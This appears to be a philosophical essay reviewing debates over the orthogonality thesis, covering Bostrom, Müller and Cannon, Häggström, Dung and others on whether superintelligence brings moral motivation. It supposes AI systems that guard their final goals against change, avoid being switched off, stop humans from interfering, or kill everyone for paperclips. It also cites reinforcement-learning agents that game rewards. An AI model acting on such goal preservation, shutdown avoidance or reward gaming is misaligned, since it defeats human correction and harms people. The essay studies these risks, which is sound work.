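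### Two definitions of intelligence

In 2012, Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at finding means to given ends. In *Superintelligence*, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Ethics is surely one of those domains. A machine that thought about ethics no better than a clever teenager would seem not to meet the definition, although "virtually" allows for an exception.

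This is a problem for one of Bostrom's own replies to moral realists. He had suggested that an agent could plan faultlessly and still lack some faculty it needs to understand moral facts. He kept this suggestion in the book's endnotes, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition in the main text, because a machine without that faculty would be worse than ordinary people at understanding morality, which they care about a great deal.

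Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* contains the same two ideas. He preferred the word "efficiency" to "intelligence", and judged it by whether an agent can achieve its goals in a wide range of situations. But he also required a human-level AI to do any task at least as well as the average person, including tasks such as debating the proper role of religion in politics. A superhuman AI would beat the best human at "all (or almost all) tasks". Where there is no clear scale, as with works of art, he expected most people to rank the AI's work among the very best.

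Applied to ethics, that last test would measure how good people thought the machine's moral arguments were. A machine could pass by being persuasive, even if its conclusions were false and it did not care about them.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for fearing AI depends on confusing these two ideas of intelligence. Müller and Cannon reconstruct that case as follows:

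1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

They think that both premises are true on the right interpretation, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without questioning the goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

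One way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could realise there are better things to care about. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence could not do the same.

Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play the board game Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they process only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether its goal is worth having.

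Müller and Cannon illustrate the question with a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who warn about AI expect this system to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or improve its chances by killing everyone. They do not seem to expect it to realise that stabbing its opponent would hurt her, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between these two groups of thoughts is arbitrary.

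The two groups differ in a principled way, since only the first helps the machine win. But a defender of the orthogonality thesis doesn't need to deny that the machine can have the others. In a LessWrong discussion started by one of the paper's authors, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the authors explained that they interpret the thesis as implying that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A participant replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another, who described himself as "very much a moral realist", granted that the machine could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked how knowing this would change its behaviour.

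Müller and Cannon's comparison between a foot soldier and a general has a similar weakness. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders, whereas the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They conclude from this that general intelligence involves more than solving a given problem. But the general still wants to win the war. A paperclip maximiser that gave up one factory to save ten others would be thinking the same way.

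They considered whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They replied that this assumption would need a substantial defence, and that anyone who made it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The second point seems backwards, because the thesis is the claim that agents like this are possible, including a superintelligent machine that knows it ought to spare people and makes paperclips out of them anyway.

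### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied two months after the paper appeared. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argued that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to achieve goals. A machine with enough of that ability could turn the world into paperclips. He found it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal.

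Häggström accepted that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and would sometimes do so, although how often might depend on its design. But like Bostrom, he expected it to protect the goal it had. If a paperclip maximiser wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. Häggström's exception was a case in which a more powerful machine promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agreed to care about ecosystems, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it came across if the maximiser refused. The maximiser would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

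The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, it had never been a true paperclip maximiser, and its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. Later in the paper he admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is what Lindenfors was questioning. We can't find out how a machine will behave by defining "goal" so that a machine that abandons a goal never had it.

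A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that it also matters when a machine reflects on ethics. A machine obsessed with Go might be too busy to think about ethics until it had proved every theorem about the game. It might then conclude that Go didn't matter, but it would have destroyed all life 30 million years earlier.

Häggström then asked what would have to be true for moral knowledge to stop the machine. He gave three conditions:

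- Moral realism is true.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act in accordance with it.

He called the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". (He named the second condition "moral cognitivism", a term philosophers normally use for the view that moral judgements express beliefs.) He was sceptical of the combination but did not claim to have refuted it. He wrote that some chance of its being true would lower the risk from AI but not eliminate it.

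These conditions are almost the same as the premises of the motivating-belief objection. The third combines two of those premises, because it requires that moral knowledge compel the agent, not just motivate it somewhat. Danaher had discussed nearly the same argument in 2012. Häggström's version shows clearly how much the objector has to establish, but a constitutivist objection would not need to meet his conditions.

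The Tall Order might also be true without making us any safer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed it would have a strong reason to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so the machine would kill us all.

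Häggström developed a middle position from a suggestion of Armstrong's. A machine that kept revising its goal might eventually settle on one of several stable goals, more than the single goal that the Tall Order predicts but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. In that case, its designers would need to find out which stable goals were acceptable and start the machine close to one of them. Someone on LessWrong gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. They might give up many confused opinions, but neither has an obvious reason to start preferring the other's country.

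Perhaps the simplest answer to Müller and Cannon is in a footnote by Dung, who observes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it were better than us in a few strategically important fields, even if it weren't a superintelligence in the sense of Bostrom's book. If that is right, people who worry about AI don't need to claim that it would surpass us in "virtually all domains", and their argument doesn't depend on whether ethics is one of them.

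### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Knowing what people call right, knowing what is right, and caring about doing it are three different things a machine could achieve. A historian who thinks duelling was wrong may still predict exactly when an eighteenth-century gentleman would have felt obliged to fight a duel. She knows what his society called right, and she may also know that it was mistaken. People who believe they ought to give more to charity sometimes feel no inclination to do it.

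The early writers differed in how much moral knowledge they were willing to grant an AI, and Yudkowsky granted the most. His paperclip maximiser on Arbital can predict what people will call right. On his 2008 theory, it could also learn what is right, but it would not have to care about doing it.

Bostrom didn't say how much a superintelligence would know about morality. His definition of intelligence includes skill at prediction, which presumably covers predicting what people will approve of. His only argument about moral truth was that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if every fully rational agent would comprehend moral truths. Armstrong's definition of superhuman AI implies that the machine would be excellent at predicting and influencing people's moral opinions, but he set moral realism aside and so took no position on whether the machine would learn moral truths.

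Yudkowsky's position is the safest for a defender of the thesis because it doesn't depend on the machine lacking any ability. Bostrom's appeal to a missing faculty is useful mainly against someone who insists that understanding a moral truth *necessarily* motivates. Against anyone else, he could grant that the machine understands ethics fully.

Critics still confuse knowing what people want with caring about it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study and improve robot behaviour, takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that ethics and common sense are independent of intelligence. It presents evidence that more general intelligence brings common sense, and concludes that the paperclip scenario is unlikely. But the machine in that scenario has plenty of common sense. It knows that people don't want to become paperclips, and uses that knowledge to stop them from interfering.

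The benchmark's analysis of fictional machines may explain the confusion. Misinterpreting instructions accounted for 14.8% of the machines' bad decisions, more than any other cause, while a lack of empathy accounted for 0.5%. Greater intelligence should reduce such misunderstandings, but Bostrom's maximiser already understands its goal perfectly.

Psychologists have begun to study how common this confusion is. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe nine pre-registered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, that tested whether people assume an intelligent machine is also moral.

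### Dung's two replies

Dung published the fullest recent defence of the thesis in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2024, and began with the argument from ability: if a superintelligence is better than us at every other kind of thinking, we should expect it to be better at moral thinking too, and so to recognise that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Dung replies that the thesis is about final goals, not about whether moral reasoning is independent of intelligence. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no motive to change its goal, since changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips.

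People do change their final goals after reflection, however, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He first suggests that a machine's final goal may be like our basic biological drives, such as the need to breathe, which we can't reason our way out of. This comparison is not very convincing, because people also care about justice, knowledge and their religion for their own sake, and they sometimes change their minds about these. His better suggestion is that the process that gives a machine its goals may be separate from its reasoning, even if the two are mixed together in humans.

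Dung then turns to the argument from moral realism and internalism, which he takes from Häggström. He observes that its premises are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, while about 41% favoured internalism and about 45% opposed it. Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. To make his task harder, Dung assumes the strongest version of internalism, on which sincere moral judgement always motivates.

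Even then, Dung argues, the conclusion does not follow. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to behave well, but would say that this professor does not sincerely judge that he ought to do anything. If a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will likewise say that it did not make a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

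This is a good reply to internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Yudkowsky had already made much the same reply on Arbital, and Dung added the philosophical literature that Yudkowsky left out, including Hare's account of amoralists.

But the reply doesn't work against every internalist. Bostrom described the objection as the claim that certain beliefs would *produce* certain motives. On that view, a mind that grasps a moral truth will change as a result, whatever we call its judgements. For example, an internalist of this kind may think that nobody can fully understand what agony is like without wanting it to stop. To answer her, Dung has to deny either that a superintelligence must have that kind of understanding or that having it must change what the machine wants, and his point about the meaning of "moral judgement" does neither.

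### From seeing what is worth pursuing to pursuing it

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an April 2023 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends the view that Dung rejects. The blogger considers moral realism about 85% likely to be true and the orthogonality thesis nearly 50% likely, but still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%, so the essay does not argue for ignoring the danger.

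The essay argues that a machine far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that if it were really rational, it would then pursue pleasure. The first claim assumes that intelligence is general. According to the essay, expecting a machine to reason well only about means is like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes.

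That is a fair reason to expect a superintelligence to be able to think about ethics. A commenter doubted that it would reach the truth, because reasoning makes our beliefs more coherent and many different moral outlooks may be perfectly coherent. The author replied that reasoning also allows us to grasp new truths. Even if the author is right, the comparison supports only the first step, because knowing about black holes or calculus gives nobody a new goal.

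For the second step, the essay relies on Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about his future Tuesdays. The author thinks that a fully rational person would not have such a preference, and that a fully rational machine would likewise see that happiness is better than paperclips. But "fully rational" here partly means wanting what is worth wanting, so a fully rational machine would pursue worthwhile things by definition. The essay needs to show that a machine that is superb at planning would also be rational in that sense, and Parfit's example does not show this.

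The author also points out that evolution gave us instincts that we have learned to overcome, such as disgust at harmless behaviour. This is better evidence, because it shows that reflection can change what people want. But people who overcome their disgust usually notice that it conflicts with something else they care about, such as treating others fairly. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no other goal that could conflict with it.

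Even if both steps succeeded, we might not be safe. When discussing intelligent psychopaths, the author concedes that reason does not obviously require anyone to care about other people. A machine that cared only about its own pleasure could still have a use for our atoms. The author also agreed with a reader that the real issue is whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is likely, not whether it is possible. With this second concession, the essay no longer contradicts Bostrom's thesis as he worded it, but it still challenges the assumption that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to us.

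*Against Coercion* takes the same step with less argument. It claims that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also observes that moral agents can break moral rules, and that we deserve praise or blame only because we can. So being a genuine moral agent doesn't guarantee that the AI will follow those rules.

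### Does intending to do right require internalism?

In *Meta-ethics and AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026), the philosopher Shang Lu treats the will to do right as separate from moral reasoning. He asks when we could say that an AI has its own ethics and is not just following rules its designers gave it, and he proposes three conditions. The AI must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do what those principles require (which Lu calls moral intentionality), and be able to revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

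Lu says that this condition does not assume motivational internalism, although it seems to require a link between judging an act right and setting out to do it. An intention is a commitment to a plan, and a person can intend to keep a promise while having very little desire to. An externalist could therefore accept that an AI commits itself to acting on its moral judgements, even though those judgements do not motivate it by themselves.

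Lu is right that his condition is compatible with externalism. He says what an AI would need in order to have its own ethics, and he does not claim that moral reasoning would supply the intention. If anything, listing the two separately makes it natural to imagine a machine that has moral reasoning without the intention.

He is less careful when he suggests that because AI may come to match or surpass us in many abilities, we have no obvious reason to make an exception for ethical ones. Working out moral principles may well be an ability, but intending to follow them is not, since someone who has no wish to keep a promise need not lack any ability.

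His main analogy has the same limitation. He argues that AlphaGo's original play justified crediting it with real insight into Go, whereas the older chess computer Deep Blue seemed only to apply rules that people had given it. An AI might likewise gain real insight into ethics. But AlphaGo's insight is into how to win, an aim its designers had already given it.

### Could intelligence and good values develop together?

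Most of this later work uses arguments and citations that the early texts could have included. Häggström's Tall Order restates the motivating-belief objection, and Dung's reply to internalism draws on a debate about amoralists that was decades old by 2008. Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity is newer, but it rests on a doubt Danaher raised in 2012 about whether great skill at reasoning is compatible with every goal.

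The newest objection, which Dung attributes to Peter Railton, is about learning. Railton suggested in 2020 that the abilities a mind develops as it learns to respond to evidence and to morally important features of a situation may be closely connected. His evidence included the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, we might not be able to remove a machine's sensitivity to morality without damaging the rest of its thinking.

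Dung gives Railton the same answer as Müller and Cannon, that moral understanding is not moral motivation. This may be too quick, because Railton wrote about being appropriately *responsive* to what matters morally, and someone who responds appropriately to a child's distress does more than notice it. If that kind of response helps a mind to learn, concern for others might develop along with intelligence, without the mind having to infer it from any moral truth. The early writers could not have considered Railton's version, which appeared years later. But as Dung notes, Railton did not claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence, so his hypothesis is about which kinds of superintelligence are likely.

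*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that separating intelligence from values is highly unrealistic, because in living things the two evolved together and both serve survival and growth. That may be true of organisms, but it does not show that engineers could not separate the two. These values are also not especially moral, and a machine devoted to its own survival and growth would be at least as worrying as one devoted to paperclips.

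Dung responds to objections of this kind by pointing to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives rewards for certain results. Researchers can use it to train systems to excel at maximising almost any reward, however pointless. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game properly. Their high competence has not led them to a more sensible aim.

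These systems mostly work in narrow settings, and Dung accepts that nobody knows whether every kind of reward could also produce the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence would have. If only a few kinds could, that would limit its possible goals. He thinks an opponent of the thesis has to show something like this, namely that a system needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. This would make us safer only if those goals were good. For example, a machine might need curiosity to learn physics and still not be kind.
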